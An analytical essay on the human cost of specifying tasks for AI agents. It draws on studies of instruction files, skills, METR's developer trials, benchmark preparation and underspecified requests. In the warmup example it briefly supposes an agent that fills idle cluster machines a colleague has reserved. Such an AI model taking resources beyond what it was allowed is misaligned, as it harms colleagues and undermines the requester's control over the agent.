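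The study may understate how useful such files are in practice. Many of the original task descriptions in the lesser-known projects were too vague to test, so a model that could see the finished solution rewrote them. The new descriptions averaged about 210 words and left less missing information for the instruction files to supply. The tests also can't detect most breaches of a team's conventions, though a colleague might reject a working change because of them.

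Skills did much better in *SkillsBench*, for which Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 87 tasks from eight fields, most of which would take a specialist at least an hour. They ran each task three times with and without relevant skills on 18 combinations of model and agent software. The skills came from public collections or from contributors' earlier work, and reviewers rejected any that gave away the answer to a task. On average, skills raised the success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%.

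On a four-hour task, a gain of 16.6 percentage points is worth about 40 minutes, so a skill that took five hours to write would make up for that time after eight tasks. This estimate is probably optimistic for an ordinary skill. Li and colleagues left out tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, which raises the average, and they supplied the right skills for each task. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) points out that nearly all evidence on skills comes from such hand-picked cases, and sets out a test in which agents must choose from a whole library.

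The gains were largest where models probably knew least about the procedure. They averaged 28.8 points in natural science, 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics. On one task about caching in language models, success rose from 1.9% to 94.4% when models had a skill that included a working script with calibrated settings.

Li and colleagues had the agents in three of the combinations write their own skills before attempting the tasks, and all three combinations did worse than with no skills. The table gives the change in success rate relative to no added instructions.

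| Added instructions | Written by | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction file, popular projects | AI model | −0.5 |
| Instruction file, lesser-known projects | AI model | −2 |
| Instruction file, lesser-known projects | Project's developers | +2.4 |
| Skills, three combinations | The agent itself | −8.1 to −11.5 |
| Skills, same three combinations | Outside contributors | +18.2 to +24.8 |

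In some of the runs that Li and colleagues examined, the agent never opened the skill it had been given, so poor content is only part of the explanation. Both studies also used models that have since been replaced by newer ones. Still, the results fit the idea that standing instructions help when they contain something the agent doesn't know, and an agent writing its own instructions can add little that it doesn't already know.

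Short instructions also helped more than long ones. Skills of compact or standard length raised success by about 20 points, while the longest raised it by 0.7, although only five tasks had skills that long. Skills did harm on 13 of the 87 tasks, sometimes by steering the agent away from a simpler method that would have worked. This resembles the rigidity that Battigalli and Maggi found in contracts.

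Developers of agents have reached similar conclusions. Shihipar told Willison that Anthropic had cut the standing instructions built into Claude Code by 80% for its newest models. Wu gave the example of an instruction to always verify changes to the user interface, which is usually good advice but wasteful when the user wants a quick text correction. Willison also cites OpenAI's report, in its advice for GPT-5.6, that leaner standing instructions raised scores on some internal tests by roughly 10% to 15%.

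These results support cutting general advice more than cutting the request itself. Wu explained that Anthropic's tests mainly measure what Claude does when it has "a complete definition of a task" and all the code. Wu also said that Anthropic trains Claude to make good assumptions when a request is vague, but still advised users to be as specific as they can.

### Specifications drafted by the agent

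An agent can also draft the specification. The requester types a sentence, the agent reads the code and proposes a plan, and the requester corrects the plan before work starts. In 2025 Willison did not trust models to write prompts, but by July 2026 they were writing many of Willison's prompts.

The requester still has to read the draft. Let w be the time it takes to write one line of a specification and r the time it takes to read a drafted line and judge whether it is right. If a fraction g of the drafted lines are wrong and need rewriting, a draft of the same length saves time when

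r + gw < w.

Suppose writing a line takes two minutes, reading one takes 20 seconds, and one in five lines drafted by an agent is wrong and has to be rewritten. Reading and correcting ten drafted lines then takes about 7 minutes, compared with 20 minutes to write them by hand. But agents often write more than people would. If the agent drafts 30 lines where the requester would have written ten, reading and correcting them takes 22 minutes, which is longer than writing the ten by hand.

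Reading a draft takes much less effort than writing one when the requester can recognise a wrong choice more easily than think of the right one. A draft of the warmup request might include the line "hold the peak learning rate at 0.002 in both arms." A researcher who had forgotten about retuning would probably notice the problem when reading that line. In Tirole's terms, the draft reduces search costs as well as ink costs.

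The advantage disappears when a wrong line looks right. Someone who has never tuned a learning rate, for example, may approve a bad one. Li and colleagues describe a case in which nobody read the draft. The task was to calculate an object's mass from a 3D scan, and an agent had written a skill for it. The skill warned that the coordinates were in millimetres and included a script to convert them. In both attempts the agent ran the script and reported a mass wrong by a factor of a thousand. Someone who knew where the scan came from could have corrected the unit in seconds. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept millimetres as well, which suggests that the original request was underspecified.

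The agent can also interview the requester before it starts, and Claude Code has a built-in tool for asking the user questions. Answering three short questions usually takes less time than reading a long draft, and the answers can include information that isn't in any file. But the agent has to work out which questions matter, and every unnecessary question adds to S.

### When only the requester knows

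The view is weakest when a request is short and the missing detail exists only in the requester's head. Suppose the researcher asks about warmup because the team would like to drop it to simplify restarting after a crash. The experiment should then compare the current warmup with no warmup, and the team would accept a loss up to 0.01 worse without it. The researcher hasn't written any of this down, and the request is still the same single sentence.

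A capable agent might read the code, see that the current warmup lasts 2,000 updates, and learn from the logs that the team has compared different lengths before. It might then compare 1,000 updates with 4,000, retune the peak learning rate for each, and run enough seeds to measure the gap precisely. Each of these choices is reasonable, but the result doesn't help the team decide whether to drop warmup, and it still wouldn't if a better model made the same comparison faster and more accurately.

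Telling the agent the reason would take about 15 seconds, so S would still be tiny compared with T. But the researcher has to realise that the agent needs to know it. A draft would help if the researcher noticed that it didn't include a run without warmup, and an interview would help if the agent asked what the team planned to do with the answer.

Neither is much use when the requester can't yet say what would be acceptable. Wu told Willison that Claude usually follows a detailed description of how a feature should behave, but that the resulting interface "just isn't delightful yet." Similarly, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models may have lacked the skill, but METR's researchers would probably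 also struggle to write down in advance what makes an evaluation useful, even if they can recognise a useful one.

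## The view that requirements are found by doing the work

A longer request or a better guess by the agent helps only if the missing requirement already exists in the requester's head or the team's records. Some practitioners think that many requirements don't exist when the work starts. The requester learns what to ask for from intermediate results, so they couldn't write a complete specification beforehand, however long they spent on it.

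### Why designers have to backtrack

*A Rational Design Process: How and Why to Fake It*, a 1980s paper by Parnas and Clements, explained why no software project moves in an orderly way from requirements to finished program. The people who commission a system usually don't know exactly what they want, and can't pass on everything they do know. Programmers learn many of the details only while programming, and some of those details invalidate the design, so they have to backtrack. Textbook examples look tidier because their authors cleaned them up afterwards.

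Parnas and Clements's argument gives good reason to expect gaps in a specification, but they still wanted designers to write down the requirements first. Looking for the facts before programming reduces backtracking, even if it can't prevent all of it. They also wanted the document to mark what nobody knows yet and to list what is likely to change. A request to an agent could mark an unknown in one sentence, for example that the team hasn't decided how much extra compute a fix may use.

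### Problems that change with each attempted solution

Rittel and Webber (1973) made a stronger claim about social policy in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*. They called its problems "wicked", partly because planners can't fully state one until they have an idea for solving it. For example, poverty is partly a problem with schools if it comes from a lack of skills, and partly a problem with medical care if it comes from poor health. Planners would need a list of every conceivable solution to know what information to collect. The problem is also never finished, so planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience.

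Rittel and Webber did not consider scientific problems wicked. Scientists usually know what would count as a solution and can try things without lasting harm, whereas a city can't build a motorway just to see how it works. By that test most machine learning experiments are "tame", since a failed run wastes compute but the team can try again. The problem can still change with each attempt to solve it, however.

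### An unexplained loss spike

A loss spike is a sudden jump in the training loss during a run that was otherwise going well. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on training a set of open language models, describes spikes as a recurring problem. It reports that the gradient norm, which measures how strongly the current batch of data pushes on the model's parameters, gives little warning of them.

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find out why the loss keeps spiking and to stop it. The scenario is invented, but most of the results below come from experiments in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026).

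The researcher first has to decide whether the spikes matter. *K2-V2* (2025), which describes another open language model, reports going back to an earlier saved copy of the model only when a spike was wide. The task could end here if these spikes were narrow and rare, but they keep coming back, so the researcher wants to know the cause.

Removing suspect data does not properly fix the loss spikes. The agent can restart from before a spike and skip the batches that triggered it, but this only postpones the next one. Hiding the 0.2% of tokens with the highest loss suppresses the visible spikes, but the model learns less well. The researcher therefore has to ask why the model is so easily destabilized, rather than which batches were bad.

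The cause of loss spikes could be in the optimizer or the architecture. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) traced spikes to the running average that the Adam optimizer uses to scale its steps. Lowering a setting called β2 makes this average respond faster to recent data, and doing so made the spikes rarer. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) describes a team that cured its spikes by using a low β2 and moving the model's normalization layers, which control the size of its internal signals. Chen and colleagues instead gave the normalization layers adjustable scales, and the sudden spikes largely disappeared in five matched pairs of runs.

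If the agent makes that last change, a short test will look like a success. On a much longer run, the loss can fall normally for most of training and then rise without recovering. Chen and colleagues saw this in a model of 404 million parameters trained on 96 billion tokens. A run with a lower learning rate had followed almost the same curve and did not fail. The broken version would have met an acceptance criterion of "no spikes in the first 20,000 steps", so the researcher has to decide how long the fix must keep training stable.

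Before these late failures, the model's logits grow very large. Logits are the raw scores that the model gives to each possible next token, and Adam lets their average drift. In exact arithmetic the drift should do no harm, because adding the same number c to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged:

e^(zᵢ + c) / Σ e^(zⱼ + c) = e^(zᵢ) / Σ e^(zⱼ).

The drift is harmless in itself, but it ruins the run because of rounding. If two tokens have logits of 0.2 and 0.9, the second is about twice as likely as the first. If both logits rise by 256, the 16-bit number format common in training rounds each of them to 256, so the tokens become equally likely. Chen and colleagues found that the failure came earlier when they lowered the precision of the model's final layer, and that training with 32-bit numbers in that layer stayed stable for as long as they tested it.

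The team can now fix the drift either by using more precise but slower arithmetic in the final layer, or by training that layer with a simpler optimizer that needs its own tuning. Someone has to choose between these fixes, and the original request could not have included that choice.

The real investigation was probably less tidy than this, as Parnas and Clements would expect of any published account. Other spikes may have other causes. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists several rival explanations and treats the cause of spikes in large training runs as an open question.

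### Could the researcher plan for every result?

In principle, the researcher could write instructions for every result in advance. If each run has four possible results and the investigation takes five runs, the plan needs 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341 sets of instructions, and the agent will use only five of them. Even that plan covers only the results the researcher thought of, and someone looking for bad data may not think of rounding errors. The warmup request is different because the researcher could have settled all ten of its open choices before the first run.

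A much shorter instruction, such as "keep going until you find the cause", could replace most of the 341. An agent that can design experiments might move from suspecting bad data to suspecting rounding errors without help. The researcher would still have to say how long a run the fix must survive and which fix the team prefers. The argument that requirements are found by doing the work is therefore stronger when a result changes what the requester wants than when it changes only the next step.

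### Changing criteria while grading

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed people changing what they wanted. Nine practitioners used a tool that helped them write criteria for grading the output of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model that is now long out of date. The model had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and describe each in a sentence.

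Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants had required every item the model picked out to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted this only of most items. Another had to rethink the rule on hashtags after noticing that the model sometimes turned "#Nike" into "Nike". This participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

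Shankar and colleagues doubted that more time would settle the criteria, because participants were adapting them to the outputs of one model. The study can't show whether they were right, since participants had at most 40 minutes with the tool. Most also worked on the researchers' task instead of their own, and someone who had worked with tweets for months might have had a firm view on hashtags from the start. The two participants who changed "all" to "most" may have learned that their rule was too strict, or they may have lowered their standards to match the model.

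Later work suggests that expertise affects which criteria people identify only after seeing outputs. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), domain experts and lay users wrote criteria before and after seeing a model's outputs. Some experts added criteria about encouragement only after seeing encouraging outputs. But one nutrition expert asked in advance that cereal recommendations state the sugar content, while a language model that also wrote criteria added a similar one only after an output mentioned sugar.

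A requester who rejects a result they would have accepted last week may have learned nothing in between, because some changes of mind are just noise. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The average score hardly moved, but individual scores varied so much that a change had to exceed 4.4 points on a ten-point scale to clearly reflect a new opinion. The importance researchers gave to qualities such as originality and clarity stayed stable.

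### Which rounds count as overhead

Like the decision about retuning, the thinking between runs on the loss spike is already part of T, so it isn't a cost of delegating. Suppose the investigation takes n rounds. In each round, the researcher spends h minutes interpreting the last result and choosing the next run. Setting up the run by hand takes m minutes. Explaining it to an agent takes e minutes instead, and checking that the agent did it properly takes v. The human time is n(h + m) by hand and n(h + e + v) with the agent, so delegation saves

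n(m − e − v).

The thinking time h cancels out because it is the same either way. With five rounds and h = 30, m = 90, e = 10 and v = 10 minutes, the investigation takes ten hours by hand and 4 hours 10 minutes with the agent. Delegating adds only 100 of those 250 minutes, so a log of the researcher's total time would overstate what delegating requires. Records of how often developers clarify their requests have the same problem if they don't separate explaining from deciding.

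Agents can also help researchers make discoveries sooner. An agent could run three experiments at once, skipping the suspect batches in one, lowering β2 in another and raising the precision of the final layer in the third. The researcher would then learn in one round what might otherwise take three. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) quotes one developer who tried three approaches to the same problem in a day. Another deliberately starts user interface work with a vague request, watches what the agent builds and develops the idea from there.

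Delegating to an agent saves less time when the run itself is slow. Chen and colleagues studied failures that appear only after long training, which an agent doesn't shorten. Delegation can also delay a discovery. Parnas and Clements expected programmers to learn details by writing the program, but when an agent writes it, the requester learns those details only if the agent reports them.

### Discovery or poor preparation

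In *Vibe coding* (2025), a study of videos of people programming by conversation with an AI system, every creator's ideas grew beyond the original plan. One creator realised only while testing an application that it needed a stop button. An experienced designer might have asked for the button at the start, so testing may not have been necessary to discover this requirement.

Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, found that users could have stated many of their late requirements earlier. They had 24 spreadsheet users do one task with an agent that started work immediately and another with an agent that first asked questions and proposed a plan. Users stated about the same number of new requirements in both tasks, averaging 6.4 and 6.5. When the agent started immediately, 35% of these requirements came up only after the user had seen the agent's edits, compared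 with 10% when it asked questions first.

Preparing didn't save the users time, though. Sessions took 10.4 minutes on average with a plan and 8.8 without one, and the finished spreadsheets were similar. The tasks, such as making a household budget or choosing a film, were also well suited to asking the user questions, because people already know their own income and tastes. The researcher didn't know what had caused the loss spike, so no set of questions would have revealed it.

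In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) checked how foreseeable individual requirements were. Their 61 programming tasks include 147 groups of requirements that a simulated user adds after the first request. AI annotators predicted likely follow-ups from the earlier requests, then saw the actual requirement and judged how foreseeable it had been. One of the researchers reviewed every label.

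| What the earlier requests supported | Groups | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The general direction and the exact behaviour, with little risk in guessing | 16 | 11% |
| The general direction only, or a guess that would be risky | 26 | 18% |
| Neither, because the requirement depended on new information or took a new direction | 85 | 58% |
| Unclear or weak support | 20 | 14% |

The 85 groups probably overstate how much is discovered by doing the work. The benchmark's requests follow a planned order, and some later ones are separate features that a real user could have requested on the first day. The labels show what an agent could have foreseen, which may be much less than what the requester already knew.

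Working in rounds can also help when nobody discovers new requirements. Agents completed 40.3% of the tasks when they received all the requirements at once and 51.6% when they received the same requirements in stages. When they also received error reports, they completed 64.1%. A better result after several rounds is therefore weak evidence that the requirements were discovered during the work.

A more direct test is to give knowledgeable colleagues the original request and everything the team knew before the run, but not the result, and ask them to list the choices the request leaves open. If they raise the requirement that came up later, and the requester can decide on it without seeing the result, the requester was poorly prepared. If nobody raises it, or the requester's decision depends on the result, the run revealed something new. Some requesters should also answer the same question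 twice with no new result in between, to allow for the kind of noise that Zhang and colleagues found.

Colleagues who read the warmup request would probably ask about retuning. Before Chen and colleagues published their results, few readers of the loss-spike request would have suggested testing the precision of the final layer. A well-read colleague might now suggest that test on the first day, so a team that takes five rounds to think of it may not have read the literature.

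## How long it takes to write a task down

The three views disagree most directly about the size of S relative to T, but hardly anyone has timed S on its own. Researchers have measured related quantities, such as the time developers spend typing prompts, the total time people spend working with an agent, and the length of the specifications they write. The effort of preparing benchmark tasks gives a rough upper limit. Each measure covers only part of S or includes other things.

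### Prompting time in METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of AI tools that METR, the source of the time horizons, ran in the first half of 2025. In the trial, 16 developers completed 246 tasks of about two hours each on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers usually used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

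In the trial, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The models they used are now several generations old, so the 19% is not a current estimate. The trial is still useful here because the developers recorded their screens.

METR paid people to watch the recordings and label what each developer was doing, to within about ten seconds. After exclusions, 74 recordings remained, 44 of them from tasks that allowed AI. In those 44, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. Compared with tasks without AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share idle. The paper shows time spent prompting only in its charts and gives no figure for it in the text.

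Even an exact figure for prompting would differ from S. It would include prompts that correct a bad first attempt, which are interventions. It may also leave out the time a developer spends deciding what to ask for, because the labellers had a separate label for thinking. The developer used no AI in 16% of the 44 recordings, which lowers the average.

The labellers also began with the shortest recordings. Newman (2025), in *Not So Fast*, notes that the breakdown therefore leaves out many of the tasks with the largest slowdowns.

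Developers did some of the specification work before the recordings began, when they listed their tasks with a short description and time estimates for each. METR paid for up to two hours of this for a list of at least ten tasks, or at most 12 minutes of paid preparation per task. But METR told developers to keep the descriptions short because it didn't need to understand them, and an agent would have needed more detail.

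Having to list tasks in advance also affected which ones the developers chose. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls submitting well-scoped tasks and holding back large open-ended ones, which were harder to describe. The trial therefore probably has too few tasks with a high S. The same participant thought AI might have saved more time on the open-ended tasks, so it isn't clear whether leaving them out made AI look better or worse.

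### Knowledge the developers never wrote down

Developers often found that the AI tools lacked unwritten knowledge of the project. One explained that the team kept a particular line for compatibility with older versions because it knew what data the code would meet. The model lacked this context, and the developer found such things "very hard to give" it. Another developer complained that the AI made its edits in the wrong place, as a new contributor might. Anthropic's engineers described this cold-start problem in the same year.

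Leaving this knowledge out of a prompt saves the developer time at first, but the developer loses time later cleaning up the code or throwing it away. A short prompting time could therefore mean that the tasks needed little explanation, or that the developers gave up on explaining and repaired the results instead. An experiment could distinguish between the two by randomly varying how much developers explain and checking whether they spend less time on repairs when they explain more.

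The slowdown was larger on tasks that developers knew well and could do without looking much up, although Becker and colleagues call the evidence for this moderate. This pattern gives some indirect support for the high floor on small edits in familiar code. By contrast, a developer who had never worked with Git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at set points in a project's version control, estimated that AI had saved three hours.

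### Why the slowdown is not a measure of S

It is tempting to read the 19% as the price of explaining things to a machine. But suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it. At the shares above, reviewing and cleaning take 10.7 of the 119 minutes and waiting takes 4.8. If testing and other work take as long as before, then

prompting = 3.5 + time saved on coding and searching − extra idle time,

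with everything in minutes. If AI saved 20 minutes of coding and searching and added 5 idle minutes, prompting took 18.5 minutes. If it saved only 10, prompting took 8.5. The same slowdown fits either figure, and the prompting would include corrections as well as the original request.

Becker and colleagues identified five likely causes of the slowdown, one of which was unwritten knowledge. The developers' familiarity with the code kept T short. The size and complexity of the projects and the unreliability of the AI lowered p and raised V. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and one spent at least an hour on an attempt before discarding it. The fifth cause was overoptimism, which helps explain why developers kept using tools they were free to ignore.

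Bad output seems to be a more common complaint than prompting. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a November case study of engineers' use of AI, analysed 67 answers about how people had lost time working with coding agents. Wrong or poor output came up in 49% of them, and problems with tools, such as credentials and outages, in 24%. Prompting, managing context and steering came up in 21%, and checking in 18%. These are shares of answers, not hours, so a less common complaint could still account for more lost time.

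### The 2026 update

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when many developers were already using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The trial included ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones, who together worked on more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) published the following estimates, where a negative number means that tasks took less time with AI.

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
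|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both newer intervals include a slowdown, and METR considers the estimates unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part. They did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

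METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR believes the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates, but that the data are very weak evidence of how much larger.

The missing tasks matter a great deal to the argument about S. Jobs that take 20 hours by hand and two with AI were the most likely to be missing, and those are the jobs that defenders of short instructions have in mind.

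A reanalysis of the remaining tasks gives slight evidence in their favour. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 6% overall, 12% on tasks where the developer had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. But TFD chose the one-hour threshold to get an estimate that leaned towards large speedups.

Surveys can reach people who won't join a trial, but respondents' answers about time are hard to trust. METR (2026) published a survey in May about the value of AI-assisted work and warned that participants in its first trial had overestimated AI's effect on their time by an average of 40 percentage points.

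### Total time spent with an agent

METR (2026) also tried to estimate time savings without a trial, in a February analysis of 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff had produced in January. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work in each transcript. METR divided that estimate by the time the staff member had spent with the agent. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 for one person to about 13 for another.

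The inverses of these ratios give human time as a share of T, which was about 67% for the first person and 8% for the second. That time includes checking and interventions as well as writing requests, so S must have been smaller. A high floor on S looks implausible for the second person, at least for the tasks that person chose to delegate.

The estimates of T are the weakest part. METR compared 34 of the model's estimates with people's own and found that the model was usually within a factor of two or three, and more often too high than too low. If the true T was half the model's estimate, the shares would be 133% and 15%, and the first person would have been faster working alone.

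The estimate of human time is also rough, because METR divided each day into ten-minute windows and counted every window in which the person typed at least one message. A request that took 20 seconds to type therefore counts as ten minutes, and half an hour of reading code or planning without typing counts as zero.

The person with the ratio of 13 averaged at least 2.3 main agents running at once, compared with 1.5 or fewer for everyone else. METR counted a window only once even if the person was directing several agents in it, so running agents in parallel can lower the human time per task without shorter requests. It may also lead people to take on less valuable work. One staff member's transcripts had led to eight sets of code changes, and about 47% of the estimated T for them was for work the person would not have done without AI.

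### One project described twice

People also have to explain tasks to colleagues, so none of this shows how much of the writing is specific to AI. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals to describe one project twice, once for an AI system and once for a human colleague. The participants came from the researchers' own institution and had a lot of experience with long-running AI tools. Each chose a project that would take a few months, such as designing a note-taking tool or reviewing a field of research.

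The version for the AI averaged 346 words and the version for the colleague 175. Both usually covered the motivation, goals, milestones and open questions. The writers made three main kinds of addition for the AI:

- All 16 prescribed the output in detail. One wanted a score from 0 to 100 for how novel a research idea was, and another wrote out a sample dialogue for a script-writing assistant.
- Eight named the sources to use. The writer planning a home renovation listed the city's building and planning departments, but would not have hired a person who needed to be told about them.
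- Many set rules for when the AI must stop and report. One required it to wait for approval of its search criteria before starting a literature review.

The additions reflect what the writers expected to go wrong. One worried that an AI told to "use a database" would pick something powerful but very hard to maintain, whereas a colleague would see that the project needed something simple. Others expected the AI to choose one approach and continue without asking.

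Petridis and colleagues gave everyone 20 minutes for each version, so the study can't show whether writing for an AI takes longer than writing for a colleague. All the writers finished both versions in time. If they used the full 20 minutes for each, they wrote about 17 words a minute for the AI and 9 for the colleague.

One possible reason is that they edited less. Several writers said they would condense their thoughts for a colleague, whose attention is limited, but were happy to give an AI everything they had. A specification's length may therefore be a poor guide to how long it took to write, which is another reason to doubt arguments based on length, such as Gonzalez's point about Symphony.

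Even if all 171 extra words were additional work, writing them would take ten minutes at 17 words a minute. That is negligible for a project lasting months, but it is as long as the ten-minute plot itself takes.

Nobody ran the specifications, so the study doesn't show whether the additions were necessary or whether 346 words were enough. The writers said their documents felt complete, but some hinted that they would have to revise them once work began. They were also writing for the models of 2025, and people using newer models may feel less need to spell things out.

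### Benchmark tasks as an upper bound

Writing a benchmark task is harder than writing an ordinary request. The instructions have to work for any agent, nobody is there to answer questions, and the result is accepted or rejected using a program or a fixed marking scheme. The time this takes is therefore closer to a ceiling on S than to a typical value.

*PaperBench*, which Starace and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025, tests whether agents can replicate 20 machine learning papers from scratch. The rubrics, written with help from the papers' authors, contain 8,316 separately graded requirements, or about 416 per paper. Each rubric took an expert several full days to write.

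Replicating a paper takes even longer than writing a rubric for it. When people who had or were studying for machine learning PhDs tried to replicate a few of the papers, their best attempts scored only about 41% after 48 hours. If a rubric takes four eight-hour days to write and a complete replication would take 100 hours, writing the rubric takes 32% as long as the replication. That is a large share, but delegating the work could still save time.

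However, these rubrics are for the grader, and the agents never see them. Much of the work of writing them is checking done in advance, so it belongs at least partly to V. The agents receive the paper and some general instructions. Most of the specification comes from the paper, which was written for other reasons.

The tasks in METR's *RE-Bench* (Wijk and colleagues, 2024) probably take longer to prepare than to do. The benchmark has seven research engineering problems, such as making GPU code run faster, and human experts had eight hours for each attempt. Each problem needs a working starting point, a scoring program, and a reference solution that sets the scale for the scores. Preparing a problem therefore includes having someone solve it, which an ordinary requester would not do before delegating.

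SWE-bench's tasks are real bug reports and feature requests that people wrote for their colleagues on open-source Python projects, and it grades an agent's code with the projects' own tests. In 2024 OpenAI had 93 developers review 1,699 of these tasks to build a cleaner version, SWE-bench Verified. They flagged 38.3% as underspecified and 61.1% for tests that might reject a valid solution. Three people rated each task and OpenAI used the harshest rating, so both figures are on the high side.

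The original bug reports were usually good enough, because the people who fixed the bugs knew the project and could ask questions. Someone new to the project, with only the text, would often need more detail. But some of the extra detail is needed only to pass the tests. If a test checks for one exact error message, the request has to give the wording, even though a colleague reviewing the code would accept any clear message.

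### One task, three measurements

Prompting time underestimates S because much of the thinking happens away from the keyboard, and that time is hard to recover. *From Experiments to Decisions* (2026) tried to reconstruct the human effort behind 444 messages to Claude and Codex during a competition. The logs did not capture all the thinking, preparation and reading done elsewhere, so the reconstruction had to assume how much of each reply the person read, and how fast.

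The measures can differ widely for the same task. Suppose the researcher with the warmup question writes a 200-word request that specifies the choices that matter. Writing it at 17 words a minute takes about 12 minutes, or about 1% of the two working days the check would take by hand. A screen recording would show those 12 minutes as time spent prompting.

Suppose the researcher had also spent an hour beforehand deciding whether to retune the learning rate and how small a difference would matter. S would then be 72 minutes, or 7.5% of T. Most of that hour also counts toward T, so delegation adds much less than 72 minutes.

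Turning the same question into a benchmark task would take longer than answering it. The author would have to run the experiment to get a reference result, write a grader that accepts every reasonable design, and test the task on other people. S would be more than 100% of T, even though the question and the agent haven't changed.

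## What agents do when a request leaves things out

The three views also differ on how well agents fill gaps, which determines how much a requester can safely leave out. Several experiments test this by removing information from a complete request and comparing what agents do with each version.

### Missing goals, context and constraints

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, divide the information in a request into goals, context and constraints. The goal is the result the requester wants. Context is what the agent needs to know to produce it, such as which files to use. Constraints are limits on what the agent may do along the way. The one-sentence warmup request leaves out some of each:

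- Goal: the team is thinking of dropping warmup, so the comparison needs a run without any.
- Context: the team changed its training recipe last month. An agent that finds the old script first may test warmup at a peak learning rate nobody uses any more.
- Constraint: a colleague has reserved half of the cluster for the weekend. An agent that sees idle machines may fill them.

The right choice on one point can depend on something else the request leaves out. For example, whether to retune the peak learning rate in a warmup experiment depends on the team's goal. A team that will keep its current rate wants to know what warmup does at that rate, while a team designing a new recipe wants the best rate for each arm of the experiment.

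*LHAW* (2026) uses a similar list, drawn from failures on 33 tasks. It scores each removable piece of a request for how critical it is and how easily an agent could guess it. The weekend reservation is critical, and hard to guess unless it appears in a calendar the agent can read.

These experiments usually judge the agent's work against the complete request, even when the agent saw only part of it. If q is the complete request and r is the version with something removed, the effect measured in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) is the average of

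score(answer to r, judged against q) − score(answer to q, judged against q).

An agent loses points if it makes a sensible choice that the requester did not intend. This scoring suits a test of whether delegation saves time, because the result has to be acceptable to the requester, but a low score doesn't always mean that the agent behaved unreasonably.

### Bug fixes from a short description

In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) found that an agent can make up for a short request by doing more work. The experiment used five tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up set of real requests from Python projects. Each task had a full specification in eight sections, including a user story (what the user needs and why), acceptance scenarios for particular cases, and more general success criteria.

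Nine shorter versions of the prompt each left out one or more sections. Another version contained only the output of the failing tests. The last gave the agent the solution, and Smékal excluded that version from the comparisons. The open model Kimi K3 attempted all twelve versions of every task 15 times at each of three levels of thinking effort, for a total of 2,700 runs.

The table gives the effect of removing parts of the full specification, with 90% intervals. A turn is one step in which the agent reasons and acts.

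| Removed | Change in token cost | Change in turns |
|---|---|---|
| Everything beyond the header and user story | +29.7% (5.1 to 58.7) | +16.4% (4.9 to 30.7) |
| Acceptance scenarios | +11.6% (−5.3 to 32.3) | +7.0% (1.6 to 14.1) |
| Functional requirements | −2.4% (−11.8 to 5.8) | −0.6% (−5.3 to 3.9) |
| Success criteria | −5.4% (−12.7 to 2.4) | −1.6% (−5.6 to 2.4) |

Cutting the specification to a user story raised the cost on all five tasks, by 13% to 115%, but had no credible effect on how often the agent solved them. The average increase is uncertain because a 95% interval would just include zero. The experiment also covers only one model.

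Acceptance scenarios mattered more than success criteria, although both described much the same behaviour. Smékal concludes that concrete cases help more than general statements. But the scenarios were about three times as long, and the one example printed in full includes a few lines of runnable code, so length and code may explain part of the difference.

The agent seems to have worked out the missing details by investigating. Removing the acceptance scenarios increased the number of turns by 20% at low thinking effort but by only 2% at maximum effort, where the model reasoned at length whatever the prompt contained.

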